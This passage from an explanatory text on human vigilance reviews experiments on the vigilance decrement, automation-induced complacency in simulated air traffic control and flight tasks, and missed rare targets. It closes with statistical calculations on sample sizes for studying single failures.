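Slower scanning could triple it too:

| Period | Seconds per round | Looks in 90 seconds | Chance of noticing at each look | Signals missed | Average delay for an obvious signal |
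|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 6.4 | 14 | 0.20 | 4% | 3.2 s |
| Later, with less effective looks | 6.4 | 14 | 0.135 | 13% | 3.2 s |
| Later, with slower scanning | 10 | 9 | 0.20 | 13% | 5.0 s |

The misses are the same in both of the later rows, but only slower scanning delays the response to an obvious signal. The losses of data in the 1988 experiment were obvious signals, so they let the researchers check whether people were still scanning the screen at the same speed.

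The calculation assumes that looks are independent, so that failing on one doesn't make failing on the next more likely. This is probably untrue of real looks. Somebody who has just read an altitude and found nothing wrong may pay it less attention next time, and somebody who has stopped comparing altitudes can look at a pair 14 times without improving the chance of detection. If failures tend to cluster like this, extra time on the screen helps less than the formula implies.

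The example also assumes that everyone is equally good at the task. If every participant in the 1988 experiment had missed pairs independently at the average rates, about 89 percent would have missed at least one. Only 71 percent did, so some people missed considerably more than others. The participants also took about nine seconds to notice a loss of data, which suggests that they scanned more slowly than one round in 6.4 seconds or sometimes overlooked even the Xs at first.

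### Judgements that load memory

In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed a more general rule, that sensitivity falls during a watch only if the judgement puts a load on memory and events come quickly. He argued that in other tasks people detect fewer signals because their response criterion changes.

Psychologists call a judgement successive if the watcher must compare what is present now with something no longer present, which puts a load on memory. In a simultaneous judgement, everything the watcher needs is available at once. For example, deciding whether one of two lamps is dimmer than the other is simultaneous, but deciding whether both are dimmer than usual is successive, because the watcher has to remember how bright they usually are.

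*The vigilance decrement* describes Parasuraman's two experiments. In the first, people listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. For the simultaneous judgement, each sound was a burst of noise, and the signal was a tone within it. For the successive judgement, each sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. After every sound, participants rated how confident they were that it was a signal, so Parasuraman could calculate sensitivity separately from the criterion.

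Hits and false alarms both fell in all four combinations of judgement and speed, as they would if people became more reluctant to report a signal. Sensitivity fell only for the successive judgement at the faster rate. In the second experiment, which used flashing lights, sensitivity again fell when people had to notice that both lights were dimmer than usual, but not when they had to notice that one light differed from the other.

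Parasuraman also sorted earlier studies by type of task. A fall in people's sensitivity did not seem to depend on whether they watched one source or several. The later air traffic experiments agree in one respect, since what people had to do with the readings on a crowded screen mattered a great deal.

A matched pair of aircraft falls between the two categories. Both altitudes are on the screen, so the judgement is nominally simultaneous, but a person can read only one at a time and must remember it while reading the other. A plant operator has the same difficulty when a tank level is wrong only in relation to a flow reading on another panel. Placing the two readings side by side would reduce how much the operator must remember, but not the number of readings to check.

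Event rate is harder to translate. The apparatus set the pace in Parasuraman's experiments, whereas people who scan a display largely set their own. The pace may also affect which kind of failure appears. In *Missed signals and the vigilance decrement*, people watching rapid events missed more signals as time passed but did not respond more slowly. With slow events, people continued to detect most signals but took longer to respond. An experimenter who measured only hits would have found a large decline with rapid events and hardly any with slow ones.

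### Exceptions to the memory rule

Researchers soon found exceptions to Parasuraman's rule. In 1983 K. H. Nuechterlein and colleagues showed people a series of blurred digits, with zero as the signal. Sensitivity fell even though people could judge each digit by itself, so a hard-to-see signal can be enough to cause a decline.

A larger challenge came in 1995, when J. E. See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. According to *The vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell in the great majority of these conditions, including many outside Parasuraman's category. Faster events made the decline much steeper when people compared brightness or loudness with a remembered standard, but slightly less steep when they made successive judgements about letters or numbers. Controllers and plant operators mostly read letters and numbers, so the part of the rule about event speed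 may not apply to them.

Memory load also matters when people look for more than one kind of signal. In 1988 J. P. Gluckman, W. N. Dember and J. S. Warm had participants do two vigilance tasks together. Doing both at once reduced sensitivity more when one task was successive than when neither was, and most when both were. A supervisor who has to remember what is normal for each of several systems may therefore lose more sensitivity than a supervisor whose dials are marked with the normal range.

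Other critics doubt that sensitivity falls as often as these studies suggest. D. R. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many vigilance tasks produce so few false alarms that a stricter criterion can look like lower sensitivity. Suppose hits fall from 84 to 69 percent because people have become more reluctant to respond. False alarms should fall too, but if there was only one per 1,000 events to begin with, they can barely fall. The calculated d′ then drops by about 0.5, even though people can distinguish signals as well as before.

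To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For some participants, they also included a few animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms than ordinary objects did. When they compared responses to the four-legged animals with responses to only these other animals, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the change in criterion remained. N. W. Fraulini and colleagues replied that this argument ignored much of the evidence for a real loss, but Hemmerich and colleagues cite later work that also attributes much of the decrement to the criterion.

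In 2021, J. S. McCarley and Y. Yamani tried to separate the possible causes by varying the strength of the signals. If people adopt a stricter criterion, they need a stronger signal before they report it. If their sensitivity has fallen, their responses depend less sharply on signal strength. If they have lapses, they sometimes fail to report even the strongest signals. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three. But when other researchers applied the method to a large existing dataset in 2022, what had looked like a loss of sensitivity appeared to be lapses instead. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* presents a related theory, in which people lose the ability to keep their attention on the task but not their sensitivity to the signal itself.

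The 1988 air traffic experiment cannot settle this dispute, because Thackray and Touchstone did not calculate sensitivity. A stricter criterion is unlikely to explain the participants' misses, though. The difficulty lies in making the comparison at all, since two altitudes are either the same or different and a person who has compared them has little reason to hesitate.

A computer can compare 56 pairs of altitudes every time the display updates, and Thackray and Touchstone hoped further research would show which signals controllers most needed such help to detect. The controller would then have to notice when the computer had missed a pair, as participants had to in a 1989 experiment with a failing conflict-detection aid.

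## Monitoring automation while doing other work

A computer that finds matched pairs of aircraft takes over the part of the watch that people do worst. But a controller who comes to depend on it may stop comparing altitudes and overlook the pairs it misses. Most people who supervise automation also have other duties, which give them another reason not to check it. Around 1990, researchers began to test both risks by giving people automation that sometimes failed.

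### A conflict alert that failed twice

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students monitored the display of 16 aircraft for two hours. Half looked for matched pairs unaided. The other half saw a message in the corner of the screen each time the computer found a pair. The researchers told this group that the computer would miss a few pairs and that catching those was an important part of their task.

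The computer missed two of the 24 pairs, one about 15 minutes into the session and the other near the end. The unaided students saw the same pairs at the same times, so the researchers could compare the groups directly.

| Pair that the computer missed | Students with the aid | Students without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Early pair: average time to notice | 28.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Early pair: students who never noticed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
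| Late pair: average time to notice | 26.0 s | 23.9 s |
| Late pair: students who never noticed | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The aided students took twice as long as the unaided students to notice the early pair, a statistically significant difference. Some aided students took very long, and their times varied far more (a standard deviation of 19 seconds, compared with 7 for the unaided students). By the end of the session the groups hardly differed. Thackray and Touchstone had instead expected students to depend on the aid more and more.

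The gap closed mainly because the unaided students slowed down. The aided students were slow from the start and stayed that way. Perhaps the aid made them less watchful immediately, and two hours of comparing altitudes eventually did the same to the unaided students. Or the first failure may have made the aided students more watchful, offsetting a decline that would otherwise have appeared. With only one early failure and one late failure, we cannot distinguish between these explanations.

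The aid was still well worth having. Students took 6.6 seconds on average to locate a pair that the computer announced, whereas unaided students took about 20 seconds in the first hour and 30 in the second. Over all 24 pairs, including the two that the computer missed, the average works out at about 8 seconds with the aid and 25 without it, excluding pairs that students never noticed.

The design probably limited the harm from the failures. The computer did not signal losses of data, so the aided students still had to scan every aircraft's altitude for Xs, and they had no other duties to distract them. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students were also well motivated because they saw themselves as the backup to the computer. Both groups rated their effort and attentiveness similarly. The researchers warned that a two-hour experiment could not show what would happen with a system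 that hardly ever failed.

### Three tasks on one screen

Raja Parasuraman, who had proposed the rule about memory load, then studied people who had other work to do. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes two experiments with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified flight simulation from NASA. The simulation displayed three tasks at once, each in its own window on a 14-inch screen.

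In the tracking task, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they kept two main tanks at a set level by switching on pumps that drew fuel from several supply tanks. The pumps ran at different rates, and occasionally one failed for a minute. In the monitoring task, they watched four gauges for temperature and pressure. The pointers moved all the time, and participants had to notice when one strayed out of its normal range.

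The first experiment had 24 participants in four groups of six. In three of the groups, the computer took over one of the tasks for ten minutes at a time while the participant did the other two by hand. The computer occasionally made small errors. It let the target drift, responded late to a gauge, or was slow to switch off a pump. Participants later reported noticing 50 percent of the tracking errors, 40 percent of the gauge errors and 25 percent of the fuel errors.

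These figures may understate what participants noticed, because the errors required no action and participants had to remember them until the end of a block, when the researchers only sometimes asked about them.

The experiment also measured more directly how the tasks competed for attention. Participants responded to faults on the gauges faster when the computer was doing the tracking or managing the fuel than when they did everything by hand. They also detected more faults, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. The advantage faded with practice, so other work seems to draw less attention away from the gauges once people have learnt to do it.

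### Constant and varying reliability

In the second experiment, 24 adults did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while the computer monitored the gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, one of the pointers shifted off centre. Normally the computer detected the fault, turned on a red warning light and corrected the pointer within four seconds.

When the automation failed, the red light stayed off and a green "OK" light remained on. The participant had to notice the shifted pointer and press the key for that gauge. If the participant did not respond within ten seconds of the fault starting, the pointer returned to normal and the fault could no longer be detected. The signal therefore lasted much longer than the double jump of Mackworth's clock, but it did not remain until someone responded. A participant who checked only the green light would have missed every failure.

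Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The researchers then told them that the computer would monitor the gauges, so they should concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks. But they said that the automation was not completely reliable, and that participants had to catch any fault it missed.

Each participant completed twelve ten-minute blocks in four half-hour sessions. For half the participants, the automation's reliability (the percentage of faults it detected) stayed constant. It was 87.5 percent for six of them, which left two faults per block for the participant to catch, and 56.25 percent for the other six, which left seven. For the remaining twelve participants, reliability alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. The automation missed an average of 4.5 faults per block in both the constant and the varying condition.

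Failure detection did not differ significantly between the two conditions in the first block. From the second block onward, participants whose automation varied in reliability detected significantly more failures. Their detection rate exceeded 80 percent after the fourth block, while the rate with constant-reliability automation stayed low.

In the last two blocks the researchers switched the automation off, and participants had to catch all 16 faults themselves. Those who had worked with constant reliability improved but still did worse than the others. Everyone now had the same gauges, number of faults and other duties, so the difference must have come from their earlier experience with the automation.

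Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms an attitude to a device on first meeting it and does not revise it while the device behaves consistently. Participants whose automation always failed at the same rate would decide early how much it needed checking, while those whose automation failed at a changing rate would remain more open-minded. The researchers used the term "complacency" for the resulting poor monitoring.

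Other results ruled out some simpler explanations. The two conditions had similar detection rates during practice and similar response times, and participants who neglected the gauges did not do significantly better at tracking or fuel management.

More surprisingly, participants whose automation was a constant 87.5 percent reliable did not differ significantly from those whose automation was a constant 56.25 percent reliable, although the second group had three and a half times as many failures to find. With only six people at each level, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than when they monitored by hand.

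A designer will care most about the faults that neither the computer nor the person catches. Automation that alternates between detecting 87.5 and 56.25 percent of faults detects about 72 percent on average. If the person catches 80 percent of the rest, the two together catch about 94 percent. If the automation instead detects a constant 87.5 percent, the person would have to catch 55 percent of the faults it misses to match that total. Automation that detects more faults on average can therefore leave more undetected overall if the person watching it becomes inattentive enough. This makes the automation's reliability a poor guide to the reliability of the whole system, though it is hardly a reason to build worse automation.

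### The same gauges with nothing else to do

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gives a fuller account, with 40 participants in two experiments. Again, people who did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand detected far fewer failures when reliability was constant than when it varied, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

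When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they detected nearly every failure, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. The faults were evidently easy enough to see, but participants missed them when they had other work to do.

As in Adams's experiments, though, people detected nearly all the faults, so a decline in attention might not have shown in the detection rate. People with a single task may have become less attentive, but rarely so much that they missed a ten-second fault.

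The 1993 result also helps explain why the failing conflict alert did so little harm in 1989, when the students had no other task and the pairs stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds. Merritt and colleagues similarly conclude from later research that complacency may arise only when manual and automated tasks compete for a person's attention.

### Moving the gauges to the centre

In the early experiments, the gauges were at the side of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle. Participants may have missed failures only because they were looking elsewhere. If so, placing the displays close together, as Adams had recommended, would solve the problem.

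Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. Twelve non-pilots did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while monitoring the automated gauges in four half-hour sessions over two days. The automation's reliability was constant at 87.5 percent for six of them and alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent for the other six. As before, the automation stopped working for the last 20 minutes.

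Participants whose automation had constant reliability still monitored it poorly, while those whose automation varied in reliability did not. Neither group seemed to sacrifice one task for another. The researchers concluded that putting an automated task in the centre of the display cannot prevent people from monitoring it poorly.

Because the experiment had no group with the gauges at the side, it could not measure how much the new position helped. The new position might have raised detection somewhat in both groups without changing the difference between them. Each group also had only six people. But Merritt and colleagues mention a second attempt that failed in the same way, and the result makes sense if the problem is what people attend to. Someone busy working out which pump to switch on may have a gauge in full view and not notice what its pointer is doing.

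### One failure in half an hour

Even when the automation was 87.5 percent reliable, participants in these experiments met a failure every five minutes on average. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, reduced this to one failure in each 30-minute session. They compared three groups. The first did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand and monitored the automated gauges. The second only monitored the gauges. The third did a simple visual vigilance task instead of the flight simulation.

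With all three tasks to do, people monitored less well for the single automation failure than they did for engine faults under manual control.

In both the simple task and the three tasks together, more people detected the signal when it came in the first ten minutes of a session than when it came in the last ten. People who monitored only the gauges did equally well in both periods.

Since each session yields only one hit or miss, the equal results of this last group could conceal a small decline.

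### What the comparison with manual control can show

Molloy and Parasuraman concluded that people monitor automation inefficiently even when it fails only once. Their comparison with manual control is the most direct test of this, but a long watch can reduce detection even without automation.

Fewer people detected a signal late in the simple vigilance session than early in it, even though they had no automated gauges to be complacent about. So if people monitor by hand for less time than they monitor automation, they may do better by hand only because they spend less time monitoring.

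To isolate the effect of automation, an experimenter would have people do all three tasks in two 30-minute sessions, one by hand and one with automation, with one fault to find in each. Half would start by hand and half with automation. If people missed more faults with automation, session length, fault rarity and the order of the sessions could not explain the difference.

The two groups that monitored gauges give a clearer comparison, though of the effect of other work rather than of automation. The computer handled the gauges in both groups, but only one group also had tracking and fuel tasks, and only that group did worse late in the session than early. This fits the 1993 result that people monitor the gauges well until they have other work.

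In Adams's experiments the decrement appeared as slower responses, whereas people doing three tasks detected fewer failures late in the session than early in it. A signal that lasts long enough for someone who watches a display constantly may be too short for someone who has other work, in which case the decrement appears as missed signals.

### Is it complacent to look less often?

The word complacency implies that people checked the automation less than they should have. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures do not prove that people did so. They write that calling behaviour complacent means blaming the operator for failing to detect signals. The passage is quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on safety investigations.

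They start from the fact that a person with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously. It can therefore be best to check unreliable sources often and reliable ones rarely. A person who does this will sometimes miss a failure that begins and ends between two checks, and an experimenter who counts misses will call that person complacent. To justify the label, the experimenter would have to establish how often a person ought to check and then show that participants checked less often.

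A rough calculation for the flight simulation, where an undetected fault lasts ten seconds, shows what such a standard involves. If a participant's looks are at least ten seconds apart, they can see each fault at most once, and their chance of finding a fault on any one look equals the proportion of time that a fault is on display.

| How often the automation fails | Time for which a missed fault is on display | Looks needed to find one fault, on average |
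|---|---|---|
| 7 times in 10 minutes (56.25% reliability) | 70 s in 10 minutes | About 9 |
| Twice in 10 minutes (87.5% reliability) | 20 s in 10 minutes | 30 |
| Once in 30 minutes | 10 s in 30 minutes | 180 |
| Once in 100 hours | 10 s in 100 hours | 36,000 |

Every look takes a moment away from the tracking and the fuel. At 87.5 percent reliability, looking is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than 30 times as bad as the harm that one look does to the other tasks. If it is, the participant should look every ten seconds, which is just often enough to catch every fault. If it is not, the participant should not look at all. (In reality the first few looks probably cost less than later ones, so an intermediate rate could be best.)

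The experimenters never told participants how bad it was to miss a fault. They told them to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks, and also to catch whatever the automation missed. A participant who took the first instruction more seriously would look at the gauges less, and it is hard to call that a mistake. But a quick look would have disrupted the tracking fairly little, because the target moved slowly, and its fastest regular component took about 16 seconds to complete a cycle.

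### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

Merritt and colleagues describe three studies of eye movements in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated task. These findings do not establish whether those people looked too little, because both complacent people and people who divide their attention sensibly would look less at reliable automation.

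Performance on the other tasks is more useful evidence. If people neglect the gauges in order to do their other work better, that work should improve. In both the 1992 and the 1997 experiments, participants who monitored poorly did no better at tracking or fuel management than those who monitored well. This counts against the idea that neglecting the gauges was a worthwhile trade-off, but it is not decisive. The groups were small, and fuel management in particular varied enormously from person to person, so a modest benefit might have gone unnoticed.

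The advantage of varying reliability might reflect either complacency or rational sampling. The automation failed equally often on average in both conditions, so anyone who sampled according to the average failure rate should have looked equally often. This seems to support complacency, as does the fact that Parasuraman and his colleagues predicted the result in advance. But a person who knows that reliability can change has a good reason to look more often to check whether it has, while a participant whose automation has failed at the same rate for an hour has less to learn from another look. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a model of what each look is worth.

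Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built a model that assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and found the strategy with the lowest penalty. That strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. The calculation above gives a similar answer whenever missing a fault is more than 30 times as bad as looking once, because a participant should then look every ten seconds whether reliability is 56.25 or 87.5 percent.

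Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention less efficiently than the other participants, so by the model's standard they were not sampling optimally. However, they became more efficient over time. If growing trust in the automation had been making them complacent, they should have become less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

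This is the best attempt to test the two accounts against each other, but it fully supports neither. The participants fell short of the optimum, as the complacency account requires, but they moved toward it, and they may simply have been learning how to combine three unfamiliar tasks. The conclusion also depends on the penalties set in the model. With a much smaller penalty for a missed fault, the same people could be found to have looked at the gauges too often.

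Researchers' views have since moved closer to Moray and Inagaki's. A review that Merritt and colleagues quote describes complacency as an allocation of attention that favours manual tasks over automated ones and may be rational when the automation is very reliable. Some researchers now define complacency by comparing how often operators check the automation with the optimal rate, which avoids circularly inferring complacency from the failures it is supposed to explain.

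Other researchers look for differences between people. Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire about attitudes to automation and gave it to 475 people online. Answers to the items about monitoring correlated moderately (0.42 in size) with how often people said they would check the automation in imagined situations. People who dislike monitoring may well do less of it, but the study relied on self-reports, and people do not always monitor as often as they say they would.

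The dispute affects how to improve monitoring. If people look too rarely because they have too favourable a view of the automation, training that exposes them to varied failures might correct that view, as varying reliability seemed to do in the experiments. If they look rarely because they have other work and rarely find anything when they look, telling them to be more vigilant will either fail or make their other work worse. Making failures easier to catch would be more useful. If a fault stayed on the gauge for a minute instead of ten seconds, people could catch it by looking once a minute instead of six times, provided that the system can safely wait that long.

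## Failures that almost never happen

In Parasuraman's flight simulation, the automation failed every few minutes, so participants had plenty of chances to learn how far to rely on it. Some people who supervise automation may never see a serious failure in their career. People seem to miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, but their performance is then hard to measure because an experiment with few failures yields very little data.

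### Failure rates in the laboratory and at work

Most vigilance experiments use between about a dozen signals an hour and several a minute, but a few researchers have used far fewer. Loeb and Binford (1970), in *Examination of some factors influencing performance on an auditory monitoring task*, gave listeners only one signal per session. Molloy and Parasuraman later used one automation failure in half an hour.

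Failure rates in working systems can be far lower. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, mention systems that fail once every 10 million hours of use. They take this figure from earlier work and don't define failure. It presumably refers to serious failures of very safe systems, since minor faults such as a bad sensor reading must be more common.

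| Task | Average time between signals or failures |
|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock test | 2.5 minutes |
| Adams's air-defence display, at the slower rate | 5 minutes |
| Molloy and Parasuraman's flight simulation | 30 minutes |
| A system that fails once in 10 million hours | About 1,100 years |

Someone who supervised the last of these systems for 2,000 hours a year over 40 years would have less than a 1 percent chance of ever seeing it fail.

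Baggage screeners and radiologists also look for rare targets, but researchers measure how often these appear per bag or per scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives rates as low as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a radiologist who read 100 scans a day would encounter a target about every three days, which is still much more often than most automation failures occur.

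The number of signals per hour and the proportion of items that are signals are not interchangeable. In *Variation in performance on auditory and visual monitoring tasks*, Loeb and Binford had seven groups detect double jumps of a light spot and louder pulses in a series of noises. Each group had a different combination of signal rate and event rate (the rate of all items, including signals). The event rate affected performance more than the signal rate did, and groups with the same proportion of signals did not perform alike. So an experimenter cannot reproduce a failure that occurs once a month just by making one picture in 100 a target.

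### Rare targets in visual search

Most of the evidence on rarity comes from visual search, in which people look at a series of pictures and report whether each contains a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues were the first to study how target rarity affects these searches. Their participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

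Signal detection theory explains how people could miss more targets without seeing any worse. If targets are rare, a doubtful shape is probably not a target, so a person who wants to minimize mistakes should demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. The table shows the results of following this policy perfectly with a constant sensitivity (d′) of 3.

| Pictures that contain a target | Targets missed | False alarms per 1,000 pictures without a target |
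|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 67 |
| 10% | 22% | 13 |
| 1% | 51% | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 79% | 0.07 |

The policy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is clearly wrong for a bomb or a tumour. At 1 percent prevalence, keeping the criterion used at 50 percent makes sense only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss may well be that much worse, but a person who has to stop and open every suspicious bag feels the burden of false alarms every day.

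*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the latest and largest analysis of these experiments, supports this explanation. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the response criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

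The direction of the shift is well established, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals were less likely to publish small studies with weak results. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. In most of the experiments, "rare" targets still appeared in 2 to 5 percent of the pictures, so we can learn little from them about failures that happen months apart.

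The shift was larger when the experimenter told participants after every picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare targets are by being told again and again that nothing was there. They cite an experiment on road hazards in which rarity increased misses only when participants received such feedback. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the effect for jobs in which nobody confirms each decision.

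It is unclear which of these conditions more closely resembles supervising automation. Nobody tells plant operators that they judged a tank correctly after glancing at it, but if the plant then runs normally all day, they learn that nothing was wrong.

### Wandering minds

A recent experiment challenges the idea that a stricter criterion explains most of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had people search online for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 pictures. The T appeared in 10 percent of the pictures for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the pictures, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They received no feedback on their answers, so being told of a mistake could not have prompted them to report that their minds had wandered.

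Participants missed more targets when targets were rare, and they were less accurate when their minds wandered. In most of the analyses, which covered 60 people, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. Once a statistical model included mind wandering, adding target rarity hardly improved its predictions of who would miss a target.

This study followed a smaller pilot by the same researchers, and it needs independent replication. Only 27 people searched for the rare target, and the constant questions may have changed how they thought about the task. A stricter criterion and a wandering mind could both contribute to missed targets. A person who expects to find nothing has less reason to concentrate, and then needs a more obvious target to notice it.

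In the experiments above, people judged still pictures one at a time. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) describes a task closer to monitoring. Several dots moved toward an object in the centre of the screen, and each was supposed to turn aside before reaching it. If a dot of the relevant colour failed to turn, the participant had to press a button before the dot hit the object. Participants did the task for about half an hour with 50 percent of the relevant dots failing to turn, and about half an hour with 6 percent failing.

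| Dots that failed to turn | Missed in the first 110 seconds | Missed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | About 17% |
| 6% | 40% | 76% |

Participants improved when failures were frequent but became much worse when failures were rare. The researchers advise caution about the 76 percent figure because each 110-second block contained only two of the rare failures. The trend over the whole half-hour is more reliable.

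However, participants who were given frequent failures also pressed the button eight times as often. Pressing it may have kept them alert, as making decisions seemed to do in Adams's experiments. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep failures rare but give participants something else to respond to, as often as the other group responded to failures.

### When nobody has to look

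Participants in search experiments have to look at every picture, whereas people who supervise automation decide when to look. When failures are rare, supervisors can miss one because they aren't looking, even if they would have recognised it at once.

Operators trust automation more the longer it works without failing, which is partly sensible. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it probably fails less than three times per 1,000 hours on average, since a system that failed more often would have less than a 5 percent chance of such a run. But a system that fails once per 1,000 hours on average still has a 37 percent chance of running that long without a failure. An operator with only this experience has little basis for telling whether the system fails once per 1,000 hours or once per 10 million, a 10,000-fold difference in reliability.

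Gouraud and colleagues argue that people who supervise very reliable systems come to overtrust them and monitor them less attentively. They cite several studies in which people using automation looked at the underlying information less often than people doing the work by hand. The spare attention may go to unrelated thoughts, though Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether this complacency leads to mind wandering or the reverse.

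The other reason is that checking goes unrewarded. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looking for several targets at once responded more slowly to rarer targets and missed them more often, but rarity had a smaller effect when finding a target earned a reward. This agrees with Jerison and Pickett's view that finding signals keeps people looking. A supervisor may check a reliable system 10,000 times without finding anything, and is unlikely to be praised for continuing to check.

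### One failure in three sessions

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two experiments in which participants did a flight task by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays for failures. The researchers varied how reliable the automation was and how much thought the monitoring required. They also tested whether participants could detect an automation failure that happened only once in three sessions.

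Participants monitored worse when the automation was more reliable, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. Their monitoring also worsened as they gained experience with the system, and when the displays were more demanding. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation that seems to cover the same two experiments, adds that performance on the more demanding displays kept falling with experience.

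The decline with experience is the most worrying result for real work, because an operator may use the same system for years. It resembles the vigilance decrement but extends over several sessions, so a night's rest would not necessarily reverse it. But three sessions are very little experience, and monitoring performance might level off or keep declining over months.

Participants who trusted the automation more also monitored it worse, but this does not show that trust caused the poor monitoring. More reliable automation gives people more reason to trust it and fewer failures to practise on, so trust could rise and detection fall even if neither affected the other. Bailey also found that people who reported more frequent use of automation monitored worse overall, which could reflect a habit rather than an opinion of this particular system.

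### The first failure and later ones

The first failure can differ from later ones because it changes what people expect. John Lee and Neville Moray reported in 1992 that even a single failure can considerably reduce an operator's trust in a system. A person who has just seen a gauge stick knows that gauges can stick and what a stuck gauge looks like.

In *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, participants responded to alerts from a system that monitored a simulated fetal heart rate. In one condition the system issued a single wrong alert, and no participant rejected it. Accepting a wrong alert and missing a silent failure are different errors, but both occur when someone relies on automation without checking it.

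Thackray and Touchstone's experiment with the failing conflict alert allows a rough comparison of first and later failures. Students who relied on the alert were slower than unaided students to notice the first conflict it missed, but the groups differed little on the second, which fits a first-failure effect. However, the aided students were hardly faster the second time, so if the first failure made them more watchful, the long session seems to have cancelled most of the benefit.

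An average over many failures can hide a poor response to the first. If people have a 40 percent chance of detecting the first failure and an 80 percent chance of detecting each of the next 19, their average is 78 percent. A designer who relied on that average would expect nearly twice as many people to catch the first failure as actually would. For a system that fails less than once in an operator's career, the detection rate for the first failure is the one that matters.

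An experimenter can measure detection of the first failure only once per person. Warning participants that the automation may fail also weakens the test, though leaving out the warning may make the task unfair, since real operators know that equipment can fail.

### One yes or no per person

A single failure yields one result from each participant, a detection or a miss. Groups of 12 are common in research on automation, but 12 results give only a rough estimate of the detection rate.

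An exact 95% interval shows how rough the estimated detection rate is. If 5 of 12 people detect a failure, the lower limit is the true rate at which 5 or more detections would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true rate at which 5 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

| People who detected the failure | Detection rate in the experiment | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
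|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 42% | 15% to 72% |
| 7 of 12 | 58% | 28% to 85% |
| 10 of 12 | 83% | 52% to 98% |

These intervals overlap considerably. Suppose 5 of 12 people detect a failure with one display and 10 of 12 detect it with another. Detection is twice as high with the second display, but a difference at least this large would arise about 9 percent of the time if the displays were equally good (Fisher's exact test). For 7 and 10 detections, the figure is 37 percent. A result of "no significant difference" from groups of this size therefore provides almost no evidence that two designs are equally safe.

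Now suppose that the true detection rates are 60 and 80 percent. The better design halves the number of misses, which would be a large improvement. An experimenter who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false positive and wants an 80 percent chance of finding the difference needs this many people in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 81.2

Here 0.7 is the average of the two detection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Rounding up gives 82 people per group, or 164 in all. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, needs about 91 per group.

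An experimenter can recruit fewer people by giving each person more failures. A person who misses one failure is more likely to miss another, so ten results from one person provide less information than one result from each of ten people. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, ten failures per person would still reduce the number of people needed per group from 82 to 23. But failures would then be ten times as common, and nine of each person's ten would no longer be first failures.

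Waiting for failures at a realistic rate is not practical either. If each of the 164 people watches for half an hour and meets one failure, the experiment takes 82 hours. At one failure per 100 hours, the same number of failures would take 16,400 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person.

### Partial remedies

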